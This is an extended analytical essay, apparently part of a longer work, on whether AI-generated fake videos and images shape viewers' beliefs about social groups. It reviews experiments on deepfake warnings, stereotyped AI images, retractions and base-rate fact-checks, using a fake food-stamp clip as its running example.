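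In explaining why people hold such beliefs, Williams stresses what they want to believe, but Ben may simply have heard about fraud from a cousin who works in a corner store. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and Rand dispute that partisan motives explain why people fall for fake news, and link it to careless reasoning, lack of knowledge and reliance on what seems familiar. Their argument is mostly about event beliefs, so careless viewers can take the Atlanta woman for real and still have thought badly of recipients before she appeared.

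Comparing people who saw a clip with people who didn't can't show whether the clip created the belief or viewers already held it. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 users already think selling benefits is common, and that the platform, which has learned what users like, shows the clip to 200 of those 300 but to only 70 of the other 700. Even if the clip changes nobody's mind, 74% of those who saw it (200 of 270) will think selling is common, compared with 14% of those who didn't (100 of 730), so the clip will appear to have had a large effect. Shares are no better as evidence, because Pennycook and Rand find a large gap between what people believe and what they will share.

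An experiment could do better by asking people for their estimate first, then choosing at random who sees the clip, and finally telling some of the viewers that it is fake. The three views predict different results:

| Where the belief about the group comes from | Estimate after seeing the clip | Estimate after learning it is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that the event happened | Rises | Falls back |
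| Having a vivid example in mind | Rises | Stays up |
| What the viewer already thought | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The experiment would need enough participants with no firm opinion about the group, because the result in Ben's row of the table is likely whichever view is right. It should also measure how sure participants are, because if Ben counts the Atlanta woman as one more seller, his estimate would rise too little for a survey to detect, but after forty such clips he would be much harder to persuade. Asking him beforehand what figure would change his mind would show whether his belief is about numbers at all.

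Even a well-designed experiment with a single clip would not show whether earlier exemplars helped create the belief that viewers brought to the Atlanta video. For many Americans, that belief came partly from Linda Taylor, from speeches about her and from decades of news pictures in which the poor were disproportionately Black. A viewer whom no single clip can move in 2025 may seem resistant to vivid examples because he has already seen so many. To find out, researchers would have to start with people too young to have the stereotype and question them repeatedly over several years as they see more clips.

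## Whether knowing a clip is fake removes its influence

Telling viewers that a clip is fake before they watch it is a quicker test than following young people for years. It is also the most favorable test for the view that a clip influences people only if they believe the event happened. A fact-check usually arrives after someone has watched a clip and perhaps believed it, but a viewer who is warned first need never believe it. If the clip still changes her opinion, the opinion can't rest only on her thinking that the event happened.

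### A confession nobody made

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, gave viewers such a warning. Two of their three experiments used a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which a fictional local official named John Carter admits taking a bribe. The researchers filmed one actor and used software to replace his face with another actor's.

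Before watching the video, some participants read that it had been flagged as a deepfake, along with a short explanation of the term. Afterwards everyone rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say," and explained the rating in their own words. A control group watched the footage without the face swap, with slot machine noise drowning out the incriminating words. Their answers show what people thought of Carter after seeing him in the bar without hearing him confess.

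In the first experiment, the 100 participants in the control group gave Carter an average rating of −0.40, and the 75 who watched the deepfake after a warning gave him 0.87, close to "maybe yes." The difference between the groups had a *d* of 0.96, although the warned viewers' only evidence against Carter was a video they had just read was fake. They also thought him less suitable for public office than the control group did.

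The next experiment divided 275 people among seven conditions, to compare warned with unwarned viewers and fake with real footage. The last one, with 223 people, replaced the bribe with a smaller offense. Amelia Palmer, an invented vegan influencer, confesses that someone saw her eating a burger, and this time AI software generated the whole video. The table gives the share of participants who rated the person as guilty and also gave the video as a reason:

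| What participants saw | Bribe | Burger |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 62.5% | not tested |
| Deepfake, warning about this video | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real footage, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real footage, general warning that deepfakes exist | 82.1% | not tested |
| Real footage, false warning that it was a deepfake | 65.8% | 78.9% |
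| Control video with the confession drowned out | 10.4% | not tested |

In the bribe column, the gap between the unlabeled deepfake and the control video is 76 percentage points, and the warning about this video removed 39 of them, about half. The size of that reduction is uncertain because 47.1% is 16 out of 34 people, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 64%. It is much more certain that some influence survived, since this happened in all three experiments, which used different offenses and kinds of fakery.

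The general warning lowered the number of people who thought Carter guilty, but warned viewers were no more likely than unwarned viewers to think the video was fake. The warning probably made them warier of video in general. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings for this reason.

### Viewers who accepted the warning

Many people still thought Carter guilty even though they believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said they thought the video was a deepfake. When Clark and Lewandowsky analyzed these 52 separately, their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for the whole group. Of the 52, 28 relied on what Carter said in the video to conclude that he was guilty. So did 21 of the 47 people in the larger bribe experiment who thought the video was fake after either kind of warning, and 15 of the 30 who thought Amelia Palmer's video was fake.

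These viewers resemble Ben, except that he thought badly of food-stamp recipients before he saw the clip, and nobody had an opinion of John Carter before seeing the deepfake. Some participants may have had a low opinion of local officials, but the control group would have too, and few people in that group found Carter guilty. So viewers' existing beliefs can't explain why the deepfake worked.

Part of the video's influence may have been legitimate, because the viewers who accepted the warning seem to include people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether it was fake. Suppose a viewer is 60% sure that the confession is fake, and would otherwise give Carter a 10% chance of being guilty. If a real confession would prove his guilt, she should now put that chance at 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 10%, or 46%.

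Clark and Lewandowsky raise a more awkward possibility, which they call "nested fiction." Carter was a fictional man in a fictional scandal, and the deepfake was a fiction inside that one. Most viewers would judge a film character guilty of murder while knowing the film is made up. Participants who treated the whole task as a story could likewise have taken the confession as the researchers' way of telling them what Carter had done. The researchers can't rule this out, but they saw no sign of it in the written explanations, where participants discussed the video as evidence.

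### A fabricated witness

Both researchers also took part in a larger study that appeared in August 2026, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026). The study consisted of two experiments in the United Kingdom with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run crash, including a statement on road safety by a local politician, Christian Whittaker. Most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman says she saw Whittaker at the wheel. A control group saw no clip.

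Warnings lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt in both experiments, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than the control group did. The experiments had about 250 people in each condition, so their results are firmer evidence than the answers of the 34 warned viewers in the bribe experiment.

In the first experiment, the scoring could have produced some of that gap. Coders gave a participant's written summary the lowest score if it didn't mention Whittaker, and a middle score if it mentioned him with doubt. A warned viewer who wrote that a dubious video had accused him would therefore score higher than a control participant who had never heard the accusation. But the rating questions alone gave similar results, and the researchers used only those in the second experiment. The wording of the warning is another possible explanation, and it is harder to rule out. The warning called the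 content "likely to be false," so even someone who fully accepted it had grounds for a little suspicion of Whittaker.

Spearing and colleagues also tried discrediting the woman in the clip. A voiceover introduced her either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. A viewer who was certain the video was fake would have had no reason to care which she was, because she had never said anything. The bad reputation did lower guilt ratings, but the warning made less difference for the socialite than for the doctor. Even with both the warning and the bad reputation, the clip kept about half the effect it had on people who saw the doctor without a warning.

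The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because corrections often remove the effect of false claims on impressions of a person. They suggest that an accusation about a specific incident is harder to drop, since without Whittaker nobody knows who was driving. This is the same gap explanation given for the warehouse fire. It would fit Carter less well, because people had heard of the bribe only from the video and so didn't need a culprit for it.

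All five experiments measured beliefs about one person's guilt. Nobody asked participants what share of officials take bribes, or how often politicians flee the scene of a crash. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) reports that people who had seen AI-generated faces rated the same real candidates lower than people who had seen real faces did. But these were also judgments of individuals, and the researchers did not ask participants whether they thought the faces were real.

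It is unclear whether a warning should work better or worse for a belief about a group. Once the confession is gone, nothing else points to Carter, so a viewer who still suspects him has made a visible mistake, but one who still suspects food-stamp recipients can say he has other reasons, and may be right. On the other hand, food-stamp recipients exist outside any experiment, so nobody could mistake a question about them for a question about a story.

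### Pictures of financial managers

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied something closer to a belief about a group. They asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, men of all races hold 44.3% of these jobs.

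Participants saw photographs of six real people at a time, a man and a woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black), and clicked on the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times. The researchers then told them that they would see AI-generated images of financial managers, explained briefly what Stable Diffusion is, and showed them the images three at a time for a second and a half. After that, the participants made the 100 choices again.

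Participants chose a white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the images, about twice the rate expected from random clicking, and 38.2% of the time afterwards. More than half of the increase came from choices that had gone to Asian women, previously the second most popular choice. A control group that looked at fractals, which are abstract geometric patterns, went from 28.4% to 27.3%, a change small enough to be chance. The experiment had 100 participants, which seems to include the control group, so probably only about fifty people saw the images of managers.

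Participants were judging types of people, not estimating a base rate. Someone who thinks white men are the largest of the six groups among financial managers, even by a narrow margin, will be right most often if she clicks on a white man every time. The 38.2% therefore means that white men had come to look more like financial managers to participants, not that participants thought 38.2% of managers were white men. That change is close to what Ben means when he says that selling stamps is what such people are like.

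The experiment also cannot show how much knowing that the images came from AI reduced their effect, because nobody saw them as real photographs. It shows only that they still had some effect.

### Asking for a percentage

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, did ask for a share of a group. Each participant looked at six AI-generated images, answered a few questions about each one, and then gave a percentage. Some saw a uniform set from Stable Diffusion, while others saw a varied set from a version that the researchers had adjusted:

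| Group shown | Uniform set | Varied set | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefs, dietitians or journalists | Six white people | One person from each of six racial groups | What percentage in the US are white? |
| Accountants, mathematicians or tailors | Six men | Three men and three women | What percentage in the US are men? |
| Middle Eastern men | Six men with beards | Men with varying facial hair | What percentage have beards? |
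| Middle Eastern women | Six women with head coverings | Three with and three without | What percentage wear head coverings? |

For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any images. Compared with them, people who saw a uniform set gave higher percentages, except on race, where the difference was not significant. People who saw a varied set gave lower percentages on all four questions.

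The researchers told some participants that AI had generated the images and others that an artist had produced them. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. AlDahoul and colleagues had designed the experiments to detect a medium effect (a *d* of 0.5), so the experiments could have missed a smaller difference between the labels. As with the financial managers, no group believed the images were photographs of real people.

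These experiments are the most direct evidence that synthetic media used as illustrations can change people's beliefs about what is typical, even when they know where the images came from. Participants' estimates would move this way if they counted the six faces as six acquaintances. Someone who believed that 60% of Middle Eastern men have beards, as firmly as if he had known forty of them, would go from 24/40 to 30/46, or about 65%.

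AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower percentages as less biased, but they chose the mixture in the varied sets themselves. Six invented women are no better as a sample when three cover their hair than when all six do. In the farm stories discussed earlier, by contrast, the mixture that led readers to accurate estimates matched the true proportions.

The procedure may also have exaggerated the effect. Participants described each man's facial hair just before estimating how many such men have beards, so many could guess what the study was about and what answer would fit. Someone who scrolls past the Atlanta woman does not have to describe her. But she may influence viewers more than the six men did, because she moves and speaks for fifteen seconds and confesses to something, while they only look at the camera.

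### Whether the viewers were being reasonable

Glickman and Sharot point out that it can be rational to learn from an AI system if you think it knows more than you do. Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast number of internet pictures. A request for "a financial manager" doesn't specify race or sex, so the images it produces reflect something about those pictures. If 85% of them show white men, a participant could reasonably take that as a rough summary of who does the job.

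Glickman and Sharot's participants had a reason to change their minds that Ben doesn't have. If more women worked in finance, there would be more pictures of them online, and a neutral request would probably have produced different images. But the maker of the Atlanta clip could have requested it whatever the share of sellers.

The participants' reason was not very good, because the generator does not even reproduce its training data faithfully. AlDahoul and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for 10,000 images of "a person," and 65% showed men, although men and women were equally common in a sample of the training pictures. White people made up 63% of that sample but only 47% of the generated images. Participants could not have known this, so it weakens their conclusion more than their reasoning.

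The artist label is a better test of whether people reasoned this way. If people change their estimates because they take AI images as a summary of real data, they should change them less when the same images are attributed to an artist, whose six pictures wouldn't summarize any data. AlDahoul and colleagues found no such difference, which suggests that the images influenced people through what they showed rather than what people thought about their source.

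But the artist label leaves room for another reasonable explanation. Participants may have assumed that researchers who showed them six bearded men and then asked about beards had chosen representative pictures, since people in everyday conversation expect examples to be typical. To exclude this explanation, researchers would have to say outright that they had instructed the software to give every man a beard. Participants would then be in the same position as Ben, and any remaining shift in their estimates would be hard to defend.

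No experiment seems to have done this with video, or to have shown people clips of a group, labeled as synthetic, and then asked them to estimate a base rate, although one may exist because the field is growing fast. The closest study that includes welfare recipients is *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026), which blended many AI-generated portraits into one typical face for each of forty descriptions, including "a welfare recipient," "a banker" and "a felon." It showed these faces, or a table with similar information, to 291 people in the United States as evidence of bias in AI.

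Trust in what AI produces fell by a similar amount whether people saw the faces or the table. But the questions were about AI, not the real make-up of any group, so participants could have learned that the software stereotypes welfare recipients while coming to share that stereotype slightly themselves. Ding and colleagues warn that the portraits might reinforce stereotypes if they circulated without an explanation.

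### Stories and imagined events

Fiction provides an older test, since readers know its characters do not exist. Strange and Leung (1999), in *How Anecdotal Accounts in News and in Fiction Can Influence Judgments of a Social Problem's Urgency, Causes, and Cures*, had people read a story, presented as either news or fiction, about one student who was thinking of leaving high school. The story affected what readers thought about the causes of dropping out in general, whichever label it carried.

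This is a belief about a group, though about why people drop out rather than how many do. Readers may also have had good reason to learn from the fictional version. Novelists who write realistic fiction usually try to describe how things tend to happen, so a reader who knows nothing about failing schools can learn something true from a made-up student. The maker of the Atlanta clip copied the look of a news report, but viewers who know it is fake have no reason to think he cared, as a novelist would, about how recipients live.

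Strange and Leung's result is easier to explain if people don't sort their memories by trustworthiness. A story's account of how one thing leads to another makes sense whether or not the student exists. Similarly, a viewer can learn from the Atlanta woman that someone might sell $2,000 of benefits for $1,500 in cash, and later find it easy to believe that people do.

Tversky and Kahneman had offered no experiment on films or other fictions to support their suggestion about imagined events. Carroll (1978) tested the effect of imagination in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

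The participants could not have mistaken the imagined result for news, since they had made it up themselves at the experimenter's request. So a case can influence a judgment of probability without passing for real. However, Carroll studied a single event whose outcome was still open. A person who has never considered how a candidate might win learns something by thinking it through, but a viewer who imagines one more seller learns nothing about how many real ones there are.

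### Reminders at the moment of judgment

Crime and violence are far more common in television dramas than in most people's lives. Earlier research had found that people who watch a lot of television tend to give higher estimates of how common they are in real life than people who watch little. One explanation is availability, since heavy viewers can recall more examples, including fictional ones. Yet presumably almost all of them know that the dramas are made up.

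In *The Effects of Television Consumption on Social Perceptions*, Shrum, Wyer and O'Guinn (1998) tested whether that knowledge would help if people had it in mind. Before asking for estimates, they drew some participants' attention to television, for instance by having them report their viewing habits. Heavy viewers gave higher estimates than light viewers, but this difference disappeared among participants who had been reminded of television.

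The participants learned nothing new from the reminder, so they must already have known that television is a poor guide, but that knowledge hadn't affected their answers. People can know that an example is fictional and still not use that knowledge when making a judgment. Viewers of a labeled video know it is fake while they watch, but if somebody asks them about food stamps months later, they may remember the woman without thinking about where they saw her.

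The comparison between heavy and light viewers is weakened, as described earlier, because people choose what they watch. But the researchers controlled who received the reminder, so the difference disappearing after the reminder is better evidence than the difference itself. Some heavy viewers may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for and lowered their answers to avoid seeming naive.

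A reminder can only partly correct Carla's estimate of 34%, which she based on the people who came to mind. If someone reminds her just before she answers that the Atlanta woman was computer-generated, she can leave that woman out and return to 21%. She will not get down to 5%, because she still remembers real sellers more easily than real shoppers.

The viewers who judged John Carter had also read about the source minutes before they answered, yet about half of those who accepted the warning still relied on the video. One likely reason for the contrast with television is that heavy viewers could set the dramas aside and think of their own neighborhoods and the people they knew. Participants who set aside the confession could say only that it was impossible to tell about Carter. If that is right, reminding people that a clip is fake should help most when they know the group it shows from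 experience, and least when they don't, as with viewers who have never met a food-stamp recipient.

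## Whether corrections change what people believe about the group

A warning or a reminder can only help viewers disregard one clip. To estimate the group accurately, they also need information about its other members. Fact-checkers can therefore correct the event, as Duke did, or add a base-rate correction.

Researchers can also define a correction's success in several ways. Ben estimates that half of all recipients sell their benefits, thinks badly of recipients, and perhaps wants Congress to cut the program. A correction may change his estimate without changing his attitude or policy preference, so researchers who ask about only one of these can't tell what happened to the others.

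### Attitudes after a successful correction

The political scientist Emily Thorson uses the term **belief echoes** for the effects a false claim still has on people's attitudes after they accept its correction. In three experiments reported in *Belief Echoes* (2016), she found that negative political information kept shaping attitudes after a correction had discredited it, even when the correction came immediately.

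Her earlier dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2014), describes two ways an echo can arise. In an affective echo, the negative claim affects people's feelings more than its correction does, and they hardly notice. In a cognitive echo, a person knows the claim is false but reasons that its existence makes other negative claims more likely to be true. Affective echoes appeared whichever party people supported, but cognitive echoes were more likely when the false claim agreed with what people already thought.

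In a cognitive echo about food stamps, a viewer might think, "All right, that woman is fake, but nobody would bother to make such a video if it didn't go on." The first half is correct and consistent with a fact-check, but the second is a mistake because the maker could have typed the same description into Sora whatever share of recipients sell their food stamps.

*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the Atlanta clip because it used deepfakes. It describes parallel experiments in the United States and the Netherlands. More than 3,000 adults took part in three surveys over one week in 2021, according to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026). Some watched a genuine political speech, while others watched a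 manipulated one in which the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathize with the people who had stormed the US Capitol, or the moderate Dutch politician Sybrand Buma seemed to rail against immigrants.

Participants found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but watching the fakes still lowered their opinion of Pelosi and Buma. The drop was largest among people who had liked the politician beforehand, probably because the others already had a low opinion. Some participants read a point-by-point fact-check straight after the video, which made them even less likely to believe the footage but did not restore their opinion of the politician. General advice on how to spot false news had almost no effect.

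Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, without help from the fact-check. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* similarly reports that fact-checks left no durable belief echoes. A politician's reputation may recover partly because people know many other things about her and return to them as the memory of the video fades. Someone who knows no food-stamp recipients has less other knowledge of the group to return to.

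Fact-checks can sometimes repair a reputation. In another experiment, with 2,085 participants, fake videos linked an innocent politician to a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage to the politician's reputation and in some cases removed it. The designs of the two experiments don't obviously explain why their results differ, so it would be rash to treat either result as the rule.

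The Pelosi study measured one thing beyond her reputation. Hearing the fake Pelosi defend the Capitol riot changed what American participants thought of her but did not make them more sympathetic to the riot. This is somewhat reassuring, but it may not carry over to the food-stamp clips, whose message is entirely about the group.

Fakes that flatter a group could also harm it once somebody exposes them. In three experiments, Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler (2021) found that discrediting false but favorable information about politicians produced a "punishment effect" in which people turned against the politician. If the same happens with groups, a supporter of food stamps who answers the Atlanta clip by inventing a recipient who works two jobs could turn people against real recipients once the invention is exposed.

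### Taking back the robbers' ethnicity

All of this concerns opinions of individuals, but one study of retractions involved an ethnic group. In *Do people keep believing because they want to?*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2013) gave 144 students at the University of Western Australia a fictional report of a liquor store robbery. A third read that the police believed the three suspects were Aboriginal. Another third read the same and then, six messages later, that the police no longer believed it. The rest read that the suspects were Caucasian.

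Half an hour later the students answered ten questions, such as why the shop owner had trouble understanding what the robbers said to each other. Each could be answered by referring to the robbers' ethnicity or to something else. The retraction reduced the number of answers that assumed the robbers were Aboriginal, but students who had read it still gave more of these answers than students who had read about Caucasian robbers, who averaged 0.4 each. The students in the Caucasian group can't have got the idea from the report, so they must have already had it, and no retraction of a report could have removed it.

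The researchers also measured prejudice against Aboriginal people. Without a retraction, the more prejudiced half of the students mentioned Aboriginal robbers more often than the other half did. After a retraction, the two halves mentioned them about equally often. This result doesn't fit the idea that people cling to claims that suit them, which predicts that the more prejudiced students would resist the retraction.

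In a second experiment, 100 students read about an Aboriginal man who talked a bank robber into putting down his gun. This time the less prejudiced students made more use of the detail, and a retraction cut their references to it by about 60%. Some of the more prejudiced students assumed that the man was working with the robber, which fit their existing opinion of Aboriginal people.

These results count against the idea that people like Ben reject corrections because they don't want to hear them. But the students answered questions about one robbery, and nobody asked them what share of robberies Aboriginal people commit.

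The first experiment allows a rough look at attitudes to the group, because students filled in the prejudice questionnaire last, after reading the report. The researchers used the scores to divide the students into two halves. Averaging the halves gives 1.96 on a scale from 0 to 6 for students who read about Caucasian robbers, 2.36 for those who read about Aboriginal robbers, and 2.05 for those who also read the retraction. With 48 students per version, these differences could be due to chance. If they aren't, one invented robbery made students slightly more prejudiced and the retraction undid most of the increase, which is what we would expect if correcting the event is enough.

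### Giving the true rate

Correcting the event can at best return people to their estimate from before the clip, which for Ben is 50%. A base-rate correction can do more because it is evidence about the group. Suppose a trustworthy study found that 2% of recipients sell benefits, and Ben gave it the weight of 200 recipients, four of them sellers. His 20 sellers out of 40 would become 24 out of 240, or 10%. If he hardly trusted the study and gave it the weight of ten recipients, his estimate would still fall to about 40%.

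Guriev, Zhuravskaya and colleagues tested such corrections in March 2017, a month before the French presidential election (*Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics*, 2017). Their 2,480 participants lived in five regions where the far right was strong. Some read statements by its candidate, Marine Le Pen. In one, she said that she had seen pictures of migrants arriving in Europe, that 99% of the people in them were men, and that men who leave their families behind come for financial reasons, not to escape persecution.

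Le Pen drew a conclusion about the whole group from a selected sample of images, as viewers of the food-stamp clips do. In reply, participants read official figures that corrected the base rate. Of the migrants who crossed the Mediterranean in 2015, 58% were men, 17% women and 25% children. Participants also read figures on how many immigrants work, which countered Le Pen's claim that 95% of the foreigners who settle in France do not work.

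| What participants read | Knew the share of men | Thought refugees come for economic reasons | Intended to vote for Le Pen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 32% | 37% |
| Le Pen's statements | No clear change | 45% | 42% |
| Le Pen's statements, then official figures | 47% | 39% | 42% |
| Official figures only | 60% | No clear change | 40% (may be chance) |

Participants learned the figures and trusted them more than they trusted Le Pen. But the middle column also measures a belief about the group, and there the figures removed only about half of the effect of her statements. Someone can accept that 58% of the migrants were men and still think they came for the money, because the figure contradicts Le Pen's evidence without showing why anybody came. The figures did not reduce her gain in voting intentions at all, though this result is less secure than the others because the gain is statistically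 significant only after controlling for how people had voted before.

In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues tested a fact-check of Donald Trump's 2016 convention speech, which described a country overrun by violent crime. Participants in two samples, of 1,203 and 2,983 people, read about birdwatching, about the speech, or about the speech with a fact-check citing official statistics on the long fall in crime. They then rated how crime had changed on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more crime.

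In the smaller sample, Trump's supporters averaged 4.17 after both the article on birdwatching and the one on the speech. Trump had told them nothing they didn't already think. When the article on the speech included the fact-check, their average was 3.31. So a correction that gave the overall trend changed a belief people had held before they took part, which is what a correction would have to do for Ben. When the article also quoted Trump's campaign chairman dismissing the statistics, the average was 3.62, still well below 4.17.

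Trump's supporters liked him as much after the correction as before. They also rated federal crime statistics as less accurate once a fact-checker had used them (2.7 on a four-point scale, down from 3.0). The same researchers corrected his claim about lost jobs in Michigan and Ohio on the night of a presidential debate. His supporters' beliefs about unemployment in the two states became more accurate, but five days later they were just as likely to vote for him.

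Beliefs about crime and unemployment concern a country or a state, and they are probably easier to change than beliefs about a kind of person. The voting results are also weak evidence about what people think is typical of a group.

### From the estimate to the attitude

Immigration researchers have measured attitudes to a group more directly. Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants there are, and people who give higher estimates tend to be more hostile to immigration. That suggests that simply correcting the estimates might reduce hostility. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) tested this in seven experiments over eleven years, reported in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*. They typically told a random part of a national sample that about 12 in every 100 people in the country were born abroad.

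People revised their estimates, but their attitudes to immigration did not shift accordingly. In one of the experiments, estimates fell by six points among people who had read the figure and by eleven among those whose own guess the researchers had corrected, as Sides recounts on the political science site Good Authority. The attitude results were erratic in an earlier version by Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016). In 2006, people whose guesses the researchers had corrected scored 3.74 on a five-point scale of support for reducing immigration, against 3.51 for people who had only guessed. In 2008, people who had read the true figure scored 3.53, against 3.83 for those who had guessed. Later experiments found little effect in either direction.

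Hopkins and his colleagues suspect the reverse, that people who dislike immigration give a high number because it fits their attitude. If Ben's 50% likewise reflects a dislike of recipients, a fact-checker who disputes the number is addressing only an effect of that dislike. Ben may accept 2% without protest and think no better of recipients.

Immigrants' share of the population, however, doesn't show what immigrants are like. Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020), in *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, corrected beliefs about both their number and their characteristics. They asked 1,193 Americans to estimate five things: the share of immigrants in the population, the share of undocumented immigrants, and the shares of immigrants who are unemployed, in prison, or unable to speak English. Half of the participants then saw each of their guesses next to the true figure. The average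 guess for unemployment, for example, was about 24%, and the true figure was around 6%.

They repeated the experiment with 802 people on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks, and questioned most of them again four weeks later. The table gives the difference between people who saw the figures and people who didn't, in standard deviations, with higher numbers meaning a more favorable view of immigrants:

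| What the questions were about | First experiment | Second experiment | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects the figures covered, such as whether immigrants commit more crimes | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Immigrants in general, such as whether they do more good than harm | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Immigration policy | 0.05 (may be chance) | 0.06 (may be chance) | 0.12 |

The correction had less effect on views less directly related to the figures. Participants became much less likely to think immigrants prone to crime or unemployment, somewhat more favorable to immigrants, and hardly more favorable to any policy, at least on the day. Republicans and others who started with more negative views changed most. The effect did not wear off within a month, although the follow-up participants were younger and more Democratic than the country as a whole.

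The figures had less effect on what participants did afterwards. Seeing them did not make participants more likely to sign a petition for more green cards. In the second experiment, those who had seen the figures promised 36% more (42 cents) of a possible $10 prize to a pro-immigrant charity, but in the first experiment the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

In a separate experiment by Grigorieff and colleagues, with more than 19,000 people in several countries, those who learned the true share of immigrants were less likely to say there were too many, but their views on policy didn't change. The working paper *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?* identifies only one clear exception to the general pattern that information barely changes attitudes to immigration. *Immigration Is Difficult* found that explaining how hard it is to immigrate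 legally was more promising than disputing the numbers.

People can reasonably keep a policy preference after a figure is corrected. Someone who wants a smaller food-stamp program because of the deficit has no reason to change her mind when she learns that few recipients cheat. An unchanged attitude toward the recipients themselves is harder to justify. If Ben thinks badly of them because he believes half of them cheat, he should think better of them when he learns the figure is 2%. If he doesn't, that belief wasn't the reason for his attitude.

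For the Atlanta clip, then, the relevant figure is how many recipients behave like the woman, which is closer to Grigorieff's figures on crime and unemployment than to a count of immigrants. But Grigorieff's participants hadn't just watched an immigrant confess to a crime. Le Pen's statements, which refer to pictures, are the closest these trials come to an exemplar, and none of the trials tested whether people keep believing a figure after seeing a vivid case that contradicts it. General information did not correct the impressions of readers who saw only failing farms.

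### A fact-check rewritten

A standard fact-check of the Atlanta interview, using the points that Duke made, might read:

> A video that appears to show a Fox 5 Atlanta reporter interviewing a woman who sells $2,000 of her food stamps is fake. The TikTok channel that posted it says its content is AI-generated. The video is not on Fox 5's website, and a veteran of the station did not recognize the reporter.

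A longer version could deal with the group as well:

> This interview never happened. Someone made the clip by typing a description into OpenAI's video app, Sora, and could have made it even if no recipient had ever sold food stamps. Real clips of people selling food stamps are no better a guide to how common selling is, because people film the sellers they come across and not the recipients buying groceries. The government's most recent estimate is that recipients sold about $1.60 of every $100 in benefits in 2015–2017, though auditors thought an earlier estimate could be several times too low. Nobody has measured what share of *recipients* sell. Out of every ten recipients, about four are children, two are 60 or older and four are other adults. The average household gets $341 a month.

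The second version differs from the first in three ways. It explains how the clip came to exist and why that makes the clip worthless as evidence about a rate. It gives the rate with its denominator, dollars of benefits, and warns against reading it as a share of people. And it puts ordinary recipients in front of the reader in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Researchers have tested these parts to very different degrees:

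| Part of the fact-check | What experiments have found | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The interview never happened | People stop believing in the event | Whether their estimate for the group falls too |
| How the clip came to exist | A reminder of unseen numbers halved a similar mistake in Enke's laboratory task | Whether such an explanation helps in a fact-check |
| The rate, with its denominator | Rates for immigrants and crime changed people's estimates and, less often, their attitudes | Whether a rate helps after a vivid fake, and whether readers notice the denominator |
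| Ordinary cases in proportion | A representative mixture of farm stories led to the best estimates | Whether such cases help readers who have already seen a one-sided one |

The last part is hard to write. The longer version shows recipients in proportion by age because the government publishes their ages. To show sellers in proportion, a journalist might interview ten recipients drawn at random. If 2% of recipients sell, there is an 82% chance (0.98^10) that none of the ten does, and readers who have just watched the Atlanta woman may suspect that the journalist left the sellers out. If 16% sell, that chance is only 17%. Fifty interviews would be more convincing, but few people would read them.

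It would not be difficult to test the whole text in an experiment. Researchers could ask people for their estimate, their opinion of recipients and their view of the program, show them the clip, and then randomly assign them to receive no correction, the short version, the long version, or the long version with one part missing. A second survey a month later would show whether people remember the figure as long as they remember the woman. Researchers should also give the fact-checks to some people who haven't seen the clip, to test an objection to the longer version in particular.

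### Spreading the stereotype

Many readers of a fact-check have never come across the clip. They learn from the fact-check that a video exists of a woman selling her food stamps, and perhaps that many people believed it. The earlier fear that corrections strengthen belief in a claim by repeating it has not held up, but that research is mostly about belief in the claim itself. Thorson's cognitive echoes suggest how a reader could reject this claim and still become more likely to believe the next one.

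In the French experiment, participants who had overestimated unemployment among immigrants and then read only the official figures, with no statement by Le Pen, became about five points more likely to say they would vote for her. Guriev and his colleagues attribute this to salience. The figures corrected people's beliefs, which should have reduced support for Le Pen, but they also made people think about immigration, which was her subject.

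An account of how few people sell their food stamps could likewise make food-stamp fraud seem a more important problem without necessarily making it seem more common. The French participants who read only the official figures became more accurate about migrants and no more likely to think that refugees come for economic reasons. So salience is a serious objection for a fact-checker who is worried about an election, but a weaker one for a fact-checker who wants readers to have an accurate picture of the group.

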